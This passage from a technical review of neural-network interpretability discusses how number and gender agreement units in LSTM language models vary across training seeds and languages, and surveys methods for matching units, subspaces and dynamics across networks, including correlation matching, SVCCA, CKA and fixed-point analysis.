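The table lists 14 units, and no number occurs twice, as one would expect if the numbering is arbitrary. The units form 84 pairs across different networks. If all the units lie in layers of 650, each pair has a 1 in 650 chance of sharing a number, so the chance of no match is about 88%.

All 14 unit numbers are above 650, which puts the units in the second layer if Sukumaran and colleagues number them as in the English study. If important units were equally likely to be in either layer, the chance of all 14 being in the second would be about 1 in 16,000. The English units 776 and 988 and the Italian units 815 and 1100 are also in the second layer. The likely reason, which Lakretz and colleagues gave for English, is that only this layer feeds the output directly.

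Each of three seed numbers, 528, 704 and 73, was used for one untied and one tied network. The two designs have LSTM layers of the same size and differ only in the output weights. The two networks in a pair may therefore have started from identical LSTM weights, depending on the order in which the program draws its random numbers. If they did, shared starting weights were apparently not enough to put the important units in the same places, since the two networks in each pair have no important units in common.

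Unit 1174 may be an exception. It is the only unit listed for tied network 528, and it is also one of the ten units labelled in the graphs that appear to show untied network 528. This could be chance or the result of shared starting weights. Comparing the two networks' initial weights and the unit's gates in both would be an easy way to find out.

### Different divisions of labour

The French networks differ in how their units handle gender. Untied 220, untied 73 and tied 528 each have one unit that matters for the gender of both singular and plural nouns. Untied 1571, untied 704 and tied 73 each have one unit for singular nouns and another for plural nouns. Untied 528 has a general gender unit, an extra one for plural nouns and unit 958, which matters across attractors or longer distances. The first two arrangements each occur in both tied and untied networks, so sharing word vectors doesn't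 seem to decide which one develops.

The four forms of French adjectives (bleu, bleue, bleus and bleues) may explain why a network would store the gender of plural nouns separately. Each form has its own output weights, so a network can use one unit to favour both feminine forms, or one unit for "bleue" and another for "bleues". The articles may also contribute, because "le" and "la" show gender but the plural "les" does not, so the network has to get the gender of a plural noun from the noun itself. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2022) had already found that a French LSTM handled gender agreement differently for singular and plural nouns.

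These arrangements do not correspond to bipolar and unipolar coding. A unit that matters only for plural nouns could still be bipolar for gender, with opposite signs for "robes" and "sacs". The French paper does not classify its units as bipolar or unipolar, so it can't be used to check the Italian ratio of seven to twelve.

Sukumaran and colleagues write that three units consistently emerged as critical and that the other runs showed similar patterns. The table supports a weaker claim, that a few second-layer units matter in every run. Only untied 528, the network the paper concentrates on, clearly has all three kinds of unit. If they had described untied 220 instead, the typical French network would seem to have a single gender unit.

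The paper calls French unit 958 a syntax unit because of which sentences ablating it harms and how its activity looks in plots. The evidence for unit 1150 in English was instead syntactic depth and connection weights. Ablating a long-range gender unit would harm the same sentences as ablating unit 958. The plots do count against unit 958 being a gender unit, since its values separate masculine from feminine nouns less clearly than those of units 870 and 1098. Its weights into the gates of those two units would be better evidence, but the paper does not report them.

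### A masculine default in French

In the French networks, ablating gender units harmed agreement with feminine nouns far more than agreement with masculine ones. In some constructions with a misleading noun, accuracy fell by more than 40%. Sukumaran and colleagues attribute this to a masculine default, in which the networks predict masculine forms unless a unit signals feminine, much as the Italian networks predict singular verbs unless a unit signals plural.

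This seems to conflict with the Italian results for gender, where neither form was the default. The languages may differ, but the experiments were also different. The Italian average comes from joint ablations of up to ten units in 20 networks, whereas the French account comes mainly from single ablations in one network. The small Italian difference is in the same direction, with FM at 0.52 and MF at 0.56, though it is no larger than the standard error for MF. Ablating the top units together in all eight French networks, and reporting masculine and feminine results separately for each network, would make the two studies comparable.

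The French study is a short conference paper, and no longer version seems to have appeared. It reports gate and memory activity only for units in one network, untied 528. Gender units in that network open at the noun and hold its gender until the adjective or participle, often with a steady memory value, as number units do in English and Italian. For the other seven networks, the published evidence is the list of units and the sentences they affect. By the standards set out earlier, that list is evidence that the units play a similar causal role, but not that they share a gate pattern.

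### Hindi

In *A LSTM language model learns Hindi-Urdu case-agreement interactions*, Ozaki, Bhatt and Dillon (2025) trained what appears to be a single network of the same design on about 246 million Hindi word parts. A Hindi verb agrees with its subject unless the subject has the ending "-ne", in which case it agrees with the object. If the object also has the ending "-ko", the verb takes a masculine form by default. The network therefore has to keep track of the nouns' endings as well as their genders. It chose the right gender about 81% of the time.

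Ozaki and colleagues trained linear classifiers to find directions in the network's activity that show whether an ending is present, rather than ablating single units. They then reflected the activity along those directions, so that the activity for a subject without "-ne" resembled the activity for a subject with it. When neither noun had an ending, this made the verb tend to agree with the object, as the grammar predicts. Other changes worked less well. Removing "-ne" in the same way should have made the verb agree with the subject, but it only brought performance to near chance.

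The result shows that an LSTM can use information that a linear classifier finds in a combination of units, but it is unknown whether one unit would have been enough. One could check this without further training by seeing whether nearly all the weight of a direction falls on one unit, which would mean that unit carries the information. The study also lacks a comparison with random directions, as Ozaki and colleagues point out, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the network in any direction.

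Their accuracy figures show a bias towards masculine. When neither noun had an ending, the network was right on 78% of the sentences that required a masculine verb and 61% of those that required a feminine one. Hindi grammar has a masculine default, so the network may simply have learned how common each form is. This could also explain the defaults in French and Italian.

### Artificial languages and other tasks

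Researchers can decide how common each form is in an artificial language. For *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) built one with five nouns, five verbs and five adjective-like words that carry no number. Its sentences can contain several subject-verb pairs, one inside another. The researchers generated nine training texts of a million words each, varying how deeply the pairs were nested and how far apart they were, and trained small LSTMs on them with between 4 and 32 units per layer.

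They ablated single units in one of these networks. For the innermost verb, no ablation brought accuracy close to chance, which fits a number signal spread over several short-range units. For the outer verbs, removing unit 23 brought accuracy close to chance or below it at several depths, but only for singular nouns. For plural nouns, single ablations had this effect only in the most deeply nested sentences, where the important units were 5, 6, 7 and 12.

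This is the reverse of the Italian networks, which depend on their top units mainly for plural. The artificial grammar gives no obvious reason to treat the two numbers differently. If singular and plural were equally common in the training text, chance may have determined which one needed a dedicated unit. Training the same network from 20 seeds would test this, since about half of the runs should depend on such a unit for plural if chance is the cause. All 20 Italian networks depended on their top units mainly for plural, which suggests that the cause there is the language or the training text.

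Unit 23 also does more than the English and Italian number units are known to do. In sentences with three nested noun-verb pairs, its output separated singular from plural for each noun just before the matching verb. It seems to store several numbers at once on different scales, so that one noun changes its value a lot and another only a little. In a network this small, sharing a unit may be the only way to track three nouns. Lakretz and colleagues compared other networks by their accuracy on each verb and found similar patterns, but they did not report looking for a counterpart of unit 23 in those networks.

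*A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) also compares networks across seeds, but on a task without agreement, in which the network reads a word and then reproduces it. In each of ten networks, only two to four units changed performance by more than 20% when ablated individually, and almost all of them were in the part that reads the word. In every network, removing the most important unit caused errors that depended on word length. As with the Italian networks, the unit's index in one network did not help locate it in another, but removing it did similar damage in each.

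## Pairing units across networks by their activity

If two networks process the same text and the values of a unit in one rise and fall with those of a unit in the other, the two units may be counterparts, whatever they respond to. Researchers can look for such pairs without first choosing a task, as they must with ablation, which finds units through their effect on a task.

Let a_i be the activity of unit i in network A at every word of the text, and b_j the activity of unit j in network B. Their correlation is

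ρ_ij = E[(a_i − μ_i)(b_j − μ_j)] / (σ_i σ_j)

where E is the average over all words, and μ and σ are each unit's mean and standard deviation. The correlation lies between −1 and 1 and does not depend on how large the values are. Units from different layers cannot trade places, so it is usually enough to compare units within the same layer. A layer of 650 units gives 422,500 correlations, and each network has to process the text only once.

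Units can be paired by their output, h, or their memory, C, and the choice matters for number units. A long-range number unit holds its value in memory from the subject onwards, but its output gate opens only just before the verb. Correlating outputs therefore compares two such units mainly at that point, whereas correlating memories compares them all the way from the subject to the verb. It makes sense to do both.

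### Best match and one-to-one assignment

The method goes back to Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, who turned the correlations into pairs in two ways. Best matching gives each unit in network A its most similar unit in network B:

match(i) = argmax_j |ρ_ij|

Several units in A can share a partner. One-to-one assignment uses every unit exactly once, and looks for the reordering π of B's units with the largest total

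Σ_i |ρ_i,π(i)|

Li and colleagues worked with image networks and used plain correlations. The formulas here use absolute values because LSTM units can change sign.

Here is an invented example with three units in each network.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.20 | −0.70 | 0.15 |

The methods give these partners:

| Method | A1 | A2 | A3 | Total |
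|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match | B1 | B1 | B2 | 2.40 |
| One-to-one | B1 | B3 | B2 | 1.80 |
| Mutual best match | B1 | none | B2 | 1.60 |

A2 is very similar to B1, but one-to-one assignment pairs B1 with A1 and leaves A2 with B3, with which it has a correlation of only 0.20. Li and colleagues suggest that this happens when two networks use different numbers of units for the same thing. If one network has six units for human faces and the other has five, the sixth is matched with an almost unrelated unit. The same problem would arise between an LSTM with three plural units and another with two, which is a reason to compare groups of units as well.

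One-to-one assignment can separate two units that are each other's best match. Suppose A1 correlates at 0.90 with B1 and 0.85 with B2, while A2 correlates at 0.80 with B1 and 0.10 with B2. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total correlation of 1.00, while pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.65. The assignment maximizes the total, so it separates A1 from B1.

The last row of the table shows a stricter rule from *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), which keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's best match. This avoids forced pairs, but it also drops A2, which has a good counterpart. The rule sets no minimum correlation, so it can keep weakly correlated pairs.

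For number units, best matching seems the safest starting point because it doesn't force a unit into a bad pair or hide duplicates. Researchers should run it in both directions, since B3 in the example is no unit's best match and would otherwise be missed.

### What four image networks had in common

Li and colleagues trained four networks of the same design to classify photographs, each from different starting weights. The networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. In the 96-unit first layer, the correlation between a unit in one network and its best match in a second ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3. Some features therefore had almost perfect counterparts, while others had no close match in any single unit of the other network.

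For most units, especially those with high correlations, the two ways of pairing gave the same partner. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Average correlations were highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth, so a single average for a whole network can hide large differences between layers.

A correlation measures only how well a straight line relates two units' values. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the pairing with mutual information, which measures how much one unit's value reveals about the other's, whatever the shape of the relation. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

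### Why LSTM units need absolute correlations

An LSTM can compute the same outputs with a unit's sign flipped, so a perfect counterpart can have a correlation of −1. In the example above, matching by signed correlation would pair A3 with B1, at 0.20, instead of B2. It would also change the one-to-one assignment to A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3.

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, trained 18 LSTMs, each with two layers of 500 units. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, and three learned to reproduce the English. The three models for each target language learned from different sets of 500,000 sentences.

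One unit in an English–Arabic model was mostly positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense ones. Its closest counterparts correlated positively with it in the Arabic and Spanish models (0.22 to 0.66) and negatively in the French, Russian and Chinese models (−0.18 to −0.69). Matching units by signed correlation, rather than its absolute value, would have missed the counterpart in nine of the 14 other translation models.

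For each target language, the sign was the same in all three models. If the signs were independent, this would happen about one time in 4,000, so the models may have shared some of their random choices.

Bau and colleagues report that all these counterparts were among the five units that best predicted tense in their own models. Some had correlations of only about 0.2 or 0.3, so a low correlation doesn't rule out a similar function, at least between models with different target languages.

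### Ordinary text and agreement sentences

The text used for the comparison can change which units are paired. Suppose a long-range unit in network A and a short-range unit in network B are both 1 for plural and −1 for singular, and a researcher compares them at the last word before the verb. If singular and plural are equally common, the correlation is the share of sentences in which the two units agree minus the share in which they disagree. In ordinary text with a misleading attractor in 5% of sentences, the correlation is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so the short-range unit could easily be the long-range unit's best match. In templates with equal numbers of SS, SP, PS and PP sentences, the units agree in half the sentences, so the correlation is 0.

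But templates can also create false matches. Just before the verb, an ideal number unit has one value for singular subjects and another for plural ones, so any two such units have a correlation of 1 or −1, whatever the values are. A bipolar unit with values of −0.8 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with a unipolar unit whose values are −0.8 and 0. One network's singular unit has a correlation of −1 with another network's plural unit, so the two count as a perfect match if the comparison ignores sign.

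Ordinary text separates these units better, because a unipolar unit is near zero except between a subject of its number and that subject's verb. If a singular unit and a plural unit are each active on a quarter of all words, and never on the same word, their correlation is −0.33 instead of −1. The correlation between a bipolar and a unipolar unit is 0.82 under the same conditions.

Word position is another source of false matches. Bau and colleagues ranked units by MinCorr, the lowest of a unit's best-match correlations with each of the other models. In an English–Spanish model, eight of the ten highest-scoring units mainly tracked the word's position in the sentence. Sentences from a single template all have the same structure, so position could easily dominate the correlations there. Comparing units at one word position at a time removes this effect.

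As in the ablation search, the top score is partly luck, so a pair needs a second test on new sentences. If no unit in B were related to a given unit in A, the largest of 650 correlations, computed over one word from each of 600 sentences, would still typically be about 0.13. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* by choosing pairs on one set of sentences and scoring them on another. For number units, one could choose the pairs on ordinary text and score them on balanced templates.

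### Correlation above a rotated baseline

Every unit has a best match, so a researcher needs to know how high a correlation would be if single units had no special status. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, answered this with a baseline of random mixtures. They compared one run of GPT2-medium, a transformer, with four others that differed in their random seed, using 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron i they calculated

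excess_i = average over the other runs of (max_j ρ_ij − max_j ρ̄_ij)

Here ρ_ij is the correlation between neuron i and neuron j of the other run, and ρ̄_ij is the correlation between neuron i and the j-th random mixture of neurons in one of the other run's layers. If information lay in combinations of neurons rather than in single neurons, the mixtures should match about as well as the neurons do, and the excess would be near zero. The correlations are signed, which suits GPT-2 because its activation function is not odd, so its neurons cannot change sign as LSTM units can. For an LSTM, both correlations should be replaced by their absolute values.

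Suppose unit 776 had a perfect counterpart in another LSTM, and the 650 units in that layer were uncorrelated and had equal variance. Each random mixture would contain only a little of the counterpart, and the best of 650 mixtures would correlate with unit 776 at about 0.13. The excess over this baseline would be about 0.87. In real layers many units are correlated, so the baseline is higher.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, about 1.3%, had an excess correlation above 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues call these neurons universal, and say that the threshold is arbitrary. Most universal neurons had similar correlations in all four comparisons. Some responded to plurals or verb forms, and many had near-duplicates in the same model.

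The excess of the best match over the baseline can be misleading for an individual unit. A unit with a best match of 0.95 and a baseline of 0.50 falls below the threshold, while one with 0.65 and 0.10 passes. Number units could have this problem on agreement templates, where many units encode number, so random mixtures of them will encode it too and raise the baseline.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five runs of GPT-2 Small during training. The share of universal neurons was 4.74% after 100,000 steps, 5.56% after 200,000 and 5.71% after 300,000. Over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the later checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training, the share was already about five-sixths of its last measured value, so most universal neurons must emerge before then.

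Zeroing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions far more than zeroing non-universal ones, with the largest effect in the first layer. Nandan and colleagues say they compared all universal neurons with all non-universal ones. Taken literally, this means that removing about 95% of the neurons hardly changed the predictions, which would be very surprising. Random sets of neurons matched for size and layer would be a more convincing control.

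### Criticism of the baseline

Gurnee and colleagues found a larger share of universal neurons in GPT2-small (4.16%) than in GPT2-medium, and left open whether the share falls as models grow. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues pointed out that the baseline could cause the difference. For example, if a larger model raised the best matches by 0.02 and the baseline by 0.05, the excess over the baseline would fall even though the neurons matched better. Shi and colleagues proposed using the same baseline for all model sizes, but did not test whether this changes the result.

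Other evidence suggests that the baseline doesn't fully explain why the share of matched neurons shrinks with model size. Dravid and colleagues subtracted no baseline and also found this decline. They compared language models from different families, with up to 30 billion parameters, and the number of mutual best matches grew roughly as the number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. At 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched ones, so their share falls by about 60%. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend. Size is not the only influence, though, because Gurnee and colleagues found a share of just 1.26% in Pythia-160M, which is about the same size as GPT2-small.

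The criticism matters little for 20 LSTMs of the same size, but it would matter when comparing a layer of 650 units with one of 800.

de Varda and colleagues report average correlations instead of counting neurons above a threshold. They studied the residual stream, the list of numbers that each transformer layer reads and adds to. Across pairs of different models, the average best match was 0.27 for the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was small but appeared in all 12 pairs, and in a separate comparison of Pythia runs it grew during training. Two runs of Pythia-160M with different seeds reached 0.30. A rotation chosen to maximise the match did much better than the original coordinates, so most of what the models shared did not lie in single coordinates. An LSTM's gates act on each unit separately, which might make its units match better than this, but that needs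 measuring.

### What pairing would add for number units

With 20 trained LSTMs, a researcher could take one network's plural unit and list the unit whose activity is most strongly correlated with it in each of the other 19. This could reveal counterparts that ablation misses, such as a unit with a backup, because the correlation doesn't depend on whether removing the unit hurts performance. The full list is more informative than MinCorr, which would be low if even one of the 19 networks had no counterpart.

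Two units with highly correlated activity respond similarly, but they may not have the same causal role. Bau and colleagues' results support using correlation to find units that are important to a model, though they don't show that the two units in any matched pair do the same job. Zeroing the 50 units with the strongest matches in other models lowered an English–Spanish model's BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, compared with 2 or 3 points for the 50 with the weakest matches.

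Their attempts to control translations show that a unit's activity can predict a grammatical property without the unit giving much control over it. They picked units whose activity predicted a property of the translation, then changed the values of those units. Changing one unit turned past tense into present in 67% of cases. Attempts to change number succeeded in at most 37% of cases, even when they changed the top five units. One of these models had a unit whose activity was negative for plural nouns and positive for singular ones, much like the bipolar units in Italian.

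After pairing two units, a researcher should therefore ablate each in its own network and compare how much accuracy each network loses on SP and PS sentences.

Nobody seems to have paired number units by their activity across LSTM language models trained from different seeds. Bau and colleagues come closest, but their models differed in training text and often in target language, and they found the number units with a classifier, not by pairing. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* identifies agreement neurons separately in each of ten transformer runs, and follows them only between checkpoints of the same run, where a neuron keeps its index. Lakretz and colleagues compared the Italian networks' gate patterns and ablation effects, so it is still unknown how closely the activity of one network's top number unit matches that of another's.

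## Comparing groups of units and network dynamics when single units do not pair up

Two networks can store the same information without any matching units. One network might store the subject's number in a single bipolar unit, like Italian unit 815, and another in two unipolar units, like English units 776 and 988. A search for single counterparts will then find only partial matches. To detect the similarity, a researcher has to compare groups of units or compare how each network's overall activity changes from word to word.

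### One bipolar unit against two unipolar ones

Suppose that at each word, the sentence has either no subject whose verb is still to come, a singular one, or a plural one, and that these three states are equally common. Network A has a bipolar unit, b. Network B has a singular unit, s, and a plural unit, p.

| State | b | s | p | p − s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subject waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
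| Singular subject waiting | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Plural subject waiting | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last column equals b in every state, so B's two units determine b exactly. The reverse is also true, because p is 1 only when b is 1, and s is 1 only when b is −1. The networks therefore store identical information. But b has a variance of 2/3, p has a variance of 2/9, and their covariance is 1/3, so their correlation is

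ρ = (1/3) / √(2/3 · 2/9) ≈ 0.87

The correlation between b and s is −0.87, so matching single units suggests that the networks partly differ. One-to-one assignment makes the difference look larger because it can pair b with only one of B's units.

More generally, if singular subjects are still without their verbs at a fraction q of the words, and plural subjects at the same fraction, the correlation between b and p is 1/√(2(1 − q)).

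### Predicting one unit from a few others

Sparse prediction looks for a small group of units in one network that together reproduce a unit in the other. A common version, the LASSO, chooses the weights w_j that minimise

E[(b − Σ_j w_j a_j)²] + λ Σ_j |w_j|

where a_j is the activity of unit j in the other network, with its mean subtracted. The second term penalises every nonzero weight, so units that don't help get a weight of exactly zero. In the example, if B's other units are uncorrelated with these three, only p and s keep a weight. With λ = 0.1 the weights are 0.85 and −0.85, and refitting without the penalty gives the true values, 1 and −1.

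The penalty matters because an LSTM layer has many units. If a researcher records one word from each of 600 sentences, an ordinary regression on 650 units can usually fit any unit perfectly, even one with random activity. The researcher therefore also needs to test the prediction on new sentences.

Sparse prediction should run in both directions. B's units predict b perfectly, but b accounts for only 75% of the variance of p or s, because neither is a straight-line function of b. The method also does not account for duplicates. If B had two nearly identical plural units, the LASSO might arbitrarily keep one and drop the other.

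### Subspace matching

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, require the prediction to work both ways. A group of units X in one network matches a group Y in the other if some weighted sum of Y's units reproduces each unit in X, and the same holds with X and Y exchanged. The error for each unit may be at most a fraction ε of the length of its activity vector, the list of its values over all inputs. Their algorithm finds the largest match:

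1. Start with all the units of both layers.
2. Remove each unit of the first network that the remaining units of the second cannot reproduce.
3. Remove each unit of the second network that the remaining units of the first cannot reproduce.
4. Repeat until no more units drop out.

A match is called simple if it does not break up into smaller matches. Many simple matches between single units would mean that the networks have the same units, while large simple matches would mean that they share information but divide it among their units differently.

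The example with b, p and s fails this test because p + s signals whether any subject is waiting, and no multiple of b does that. With means subtracted, the best prediction of p or s from b has an error of 0.5, so step 3 removes both units for any ε below 0.5. No unit is then left to reproduce b, so the largest match is empty.

Suppose A also has a unit m that is 1 whenever a subject is waiting for its verb. Then p = (m + b)/2 and s = (m − b)/2, so b and m together match p and s exactly. A researcher who compared only number units would miss this match, because m does not encode number. English syntax unit 1150, which stays active from the subject to the verb, behaves roughly like m.

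Wang and colleagues applied the method to image networks, using five differently initialised networks in each experiment. In most convolutional layers (layers that look for local patterns in the image), very few units belonged to the largest match, and in deep networks almost none did. Layers near the output sometimes matched well overall but had few small simple matches. They attribute the good overall match to the output, since accurate networks must give similar answers. They leave open whether the networks really learned different things or subspace matching is a poor measure. The example supports the second possibility, because the largest match can be empty even when one network's units fully determine the other's.

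### SVCCA and CKA

Two widely used measures compare whole layers. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis, or SVCCA, works as follows:

1. For each network, find the combinations of units that vary most, and keep enough of them to cover most of the variance, typically 95%.
2. Find the combination in one network and the combination in the other that correlate most strongly. Then find further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
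3. Average the correlations.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, gives more weight to combinations with more variance instead of dropping the weak ones. Its linear form is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where X and Y hold the two networks' activity, with a row for each word and a column for each unit, after subtracting the means. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

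For the one-against-two example, SVCCA gives 1, because b correlates perfectly with p − s and A has no other combination to compare. CKA gives a slightly lower score, 3/√10 or about 0.95, because a quarter of B's variance lies in p + s. Both measures reflect the shared information much better than subspace matching does.

In a whole LSTM layer, SVCCA could easily leave out a few number units. If 650 units were equally active and uncorrelated, the 5% of variance that SVCCA leaves out would equal the variance of about 32 units. CKA has a related problem, which Qian and Pehlevan (2025) describe in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*. A network can contain a full copy of another network's solution and still score close to zero if the rest of its activity is large and unrelated. For example, if network A has only one unit, and network B has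 a copy of that unit plus 99 equally active, uncorrelated units, CKA is 1/√100, or 0.1.

Qian and Pehlevan avoid this by measuring how well the activity of one network, X, predicts that of another, Y:

r² = 1 − min_M ‖XM − Y‖² / ‖Y‖²

In the same example, B predicts A perfectly (r² = 1), while A predicts only 1% of the variance in B. The right direction of prediction therefore depends on the question. To learn whether a new run contains the original network's number signal, a researcher should predict the original from the new run.

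SVCCA and CKA scores also don't depend on which units encode number. Rotating a layer's activity so that number is spread over all 650 units leaves both scores unchanged. The scores don't depend on word order either, because they stay the same if the recorded activity for each word is shuffled in the same way for both networks.

### Fixed points and dynamics

A fixed point is a state that a network stays in for as long as its input does not change. If F is the rule that updates the state h, a fixed point h* for a constant input x* satisfies

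h* = F(h*, x*)

A fixed point is stable if the network returns to it after a small push. A network can use a separate stable fixed point for each thing it has to remember.

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, turned each network's fixed points into a graph that they could compare across networks. They pushed a network slightly away from each fixed point 100 times and recorded which fixed point it reached. The graph consists of the probabilities of moving from each fixed point to each other one. Two networks can have the same graph even if all their units are different.

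In the one-against-two example, networks A and B would have the same graph if each of the three states were a stable fixed point. An LSTM could also hold number without separate fixed points. A unit whose forget gate is exactly 1 and whose input gate is exactly 0 keeps any value it has, so one such unit has a continuous line of fixed points and two have a plane. The comparison would then show a difference between A and B, even though each network uses only three of its fixed points.

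Graphs of fixed points ignore how quickly and by what route the network reaches each point. A newer method, dynamical similarity analysis or DSA, uses the whole course of the activity. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) use it in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. For each network, they fit a matrix that predicts the next state from recent ones. The distance between networks with matrices A_x and A_y is then

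d = min_C ‖A_x − C A_y C⁻¹‖

where C can be any rotation or reflection. DSA therefore also ignores which units carry the activity. Its values depend on the settings, such as how many earlier states go into each prediction, so distances are comparable only when those settings are the same.

### Large sets of networks on small tasks

Maheswaranathan and colleagues used four architectures: a plain recurrent network, the LSTM, and two simpler gated designs, the GRU and the UGRNN. They combined each with two activation functions, three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units) and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, giving 96 configurations. For each configuration, they tuned the learning rate and related settings, then trained networks from 30 seeds, for a total of 2,880 networks per task.

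In the memory task, three input channels occasionally carry a 1 or a −1, and the network has to report the latest value on each. The typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of the three remembered values, with unstable points between them. SVCCA grouped the networks by architecture and activation function, but their fixed-point graphs were much more alike. The graph comparison works only when networks have equal numbers of fixed points, so the researchers left out the under 10% of networks with an unusual number, which may be the ones that solved the task differently.

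The second task was to produce a sine wave at a frequency set by the input. LSTMs with one of the activation functions did not train well, so the researchers excluded them. The other networks had one fixed point for each frequency, with an unstable oscillation around it at about that frequency. Again, comparing the networks with SVCCA separated the architectures, but comparing their fixed points did not.

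In the third task, the networks had to add up one of two noisy inputs and ignore the other. All the architectures kept the running total along a line of fixed points. The arrangement of these points depended on the activation function but not strongly on the architecture, so even here the networks shared a structure only approximately. Plain networks kept the total in a single direction of their activity, whereas gated ones, including LSTMs, spread it over several.

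On the third task, SVCCA similarity could be higher between a trained and an untrained network than between two trained networks with different activation functions. Twenty LSTMs of one design all have the same activation function, so their SVCCA scores may be high even before training. A comparison should therefore include untrained networks as a control.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues mainly compared designs, while Huang and colleagues, in a paper whose final version appeared in 2025, looked directly at differences between seeds. They trained 3,400 plain recurrent networks on four tasks, with 50 seeds per condition, and stopped training each network when it reached a set error. As a baseline for the DSA distances between networks, they split the activity of single networks in two and compared the halves. The distances between halves were on average about a tenth of those between networks,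 so the dynamics did differ from seed to seed.

They then changed the training conditions to see what makes networks trained from different seeds more or less alike. The last column of the table shows how the networks behave on trials longer than those used in training.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning (training reshapes the network more) | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
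| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty that favours simpler weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The result for larger networks holds when feature learning stays equally strong. In ordinary training, wider networks often learn features less strongly, and their dynamics may then vary more between seeds.

Huang and colleagues' distances between weights are inflated. They reordered the units of one network to fit the other as well as possible, but did not allow for sign flips, a symmetry these tanh networks share with LSTMs. Two copies of one network that differ only in signs would therefore usually count as different. The inflation may be greater in conditions where training produces larger weights.

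### One simple solution or several

Some recent studies find almost no variety among separately trained networks. Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 networks on each of three tasks, with ten seeds for each of four scales of starting weights. On every task, the networks learned essentially the same fixed-point solution, and for nearly all of them, one network's activity could be predicted almost perfectly from another's. *KPFlow* (2025) studies this "dynamic collapse" in plain networks and GRUs, and finds that the way weights enter the training updates limits the number of dimensions in which a network's dynamics can change.

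Qian and Pehlevan trained further networks with a penalty on how well their activity predicted an ordinary network's activity. These networks also learned the tasks, usually with somewhat larger errors under normal conditions, but they held information in oscillating activity instead of at fixed points. So agreement between ordinary runs doesn't show that the architecture allows only one solution. If 19 of 20 Italian LSTMs store number with the same gate pattern, the cause may be the training method as much as the LSTM design.

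Training conditions can also determine which solution a network learns. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) describes networks that solved a short-term memory task with either very slowly changing states or repeating cycles, depending on the learning rate and the details of the task. Adding a short period after the response was enough to change the mechanism. This is another reason to keep the learning rate the same in every run.

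Networks that differ only in their random seed can share some features while others vary. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks of 100 units to switch between four rhythms. In all 20, the fastest rhythm came mainly from a small group of fast-reacting units. Holding the fastest 10% of units at their average activity removed almost all of that rhythm in the typical network, while doing the same to the slowest 10% left 96% of it.

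Runs differed much more in how far the two fastest rhythms shared units. The correlation between the units' contributions to the two rhythms ranged from 0.46 to 0.92. In networks with little sharing, the active units changed with the rhythm, whereas in one network with a lot of sharing, a shift in the whole network's average activity changed the speed. Yamaguti and Nakamura examined this second mechanism closely only in that network, so it is unclear how many others use it.

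Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, show how two very different memories can do the same job. Their networks receive a number and have to reproduce it after a delay τ. When training penalises large weights, the best solution keeps the number in one lasting direction of activity, much as a long-range number unit does. When training penalises activity, the number instead passes through a chain of directions and grows just before the network has to report it. In a linear network, this second kind of memory is more sensitive to noise. If E_x is the total activity and E_q the sensitivity of the output to noise, then

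E_x · E_q ≥ τ²

With a delay of 10, for example, a solution with a total activity of 5 must have a noise sensitivity of at least 20.

In the chain solution, the directions with the most variance are not the ones that most influence the output, so SVCCA could drop the most influential directions. But these experiments changed what training rewarded, so they don't show that different seeds would produce both kinds of memory under ordinary training.

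Some differences between networks don't appear in their activity. In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* (2026), Ger and Barak built two simple linear networks with different weights but indistinguishable activity and output, even with noise in the input. When both networks learned a new task, only one stopped improving for a while. Researchers could run the same test on two LSTMs that seem to have the same number mechanism by training both on the same additional text and checking whether their number units change in the same way.

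Testing networks outside their training conditions can also reveal differences. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) sorts the solutions to each task into a few types, partly by how the networks extrapolate. Italian networks with bipolar and unipolar coding may differ on sentences that are longer or have more attractors than usual, even if they do equally well on phrases such as "the boys near the car".

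### From small memory tasks to language models

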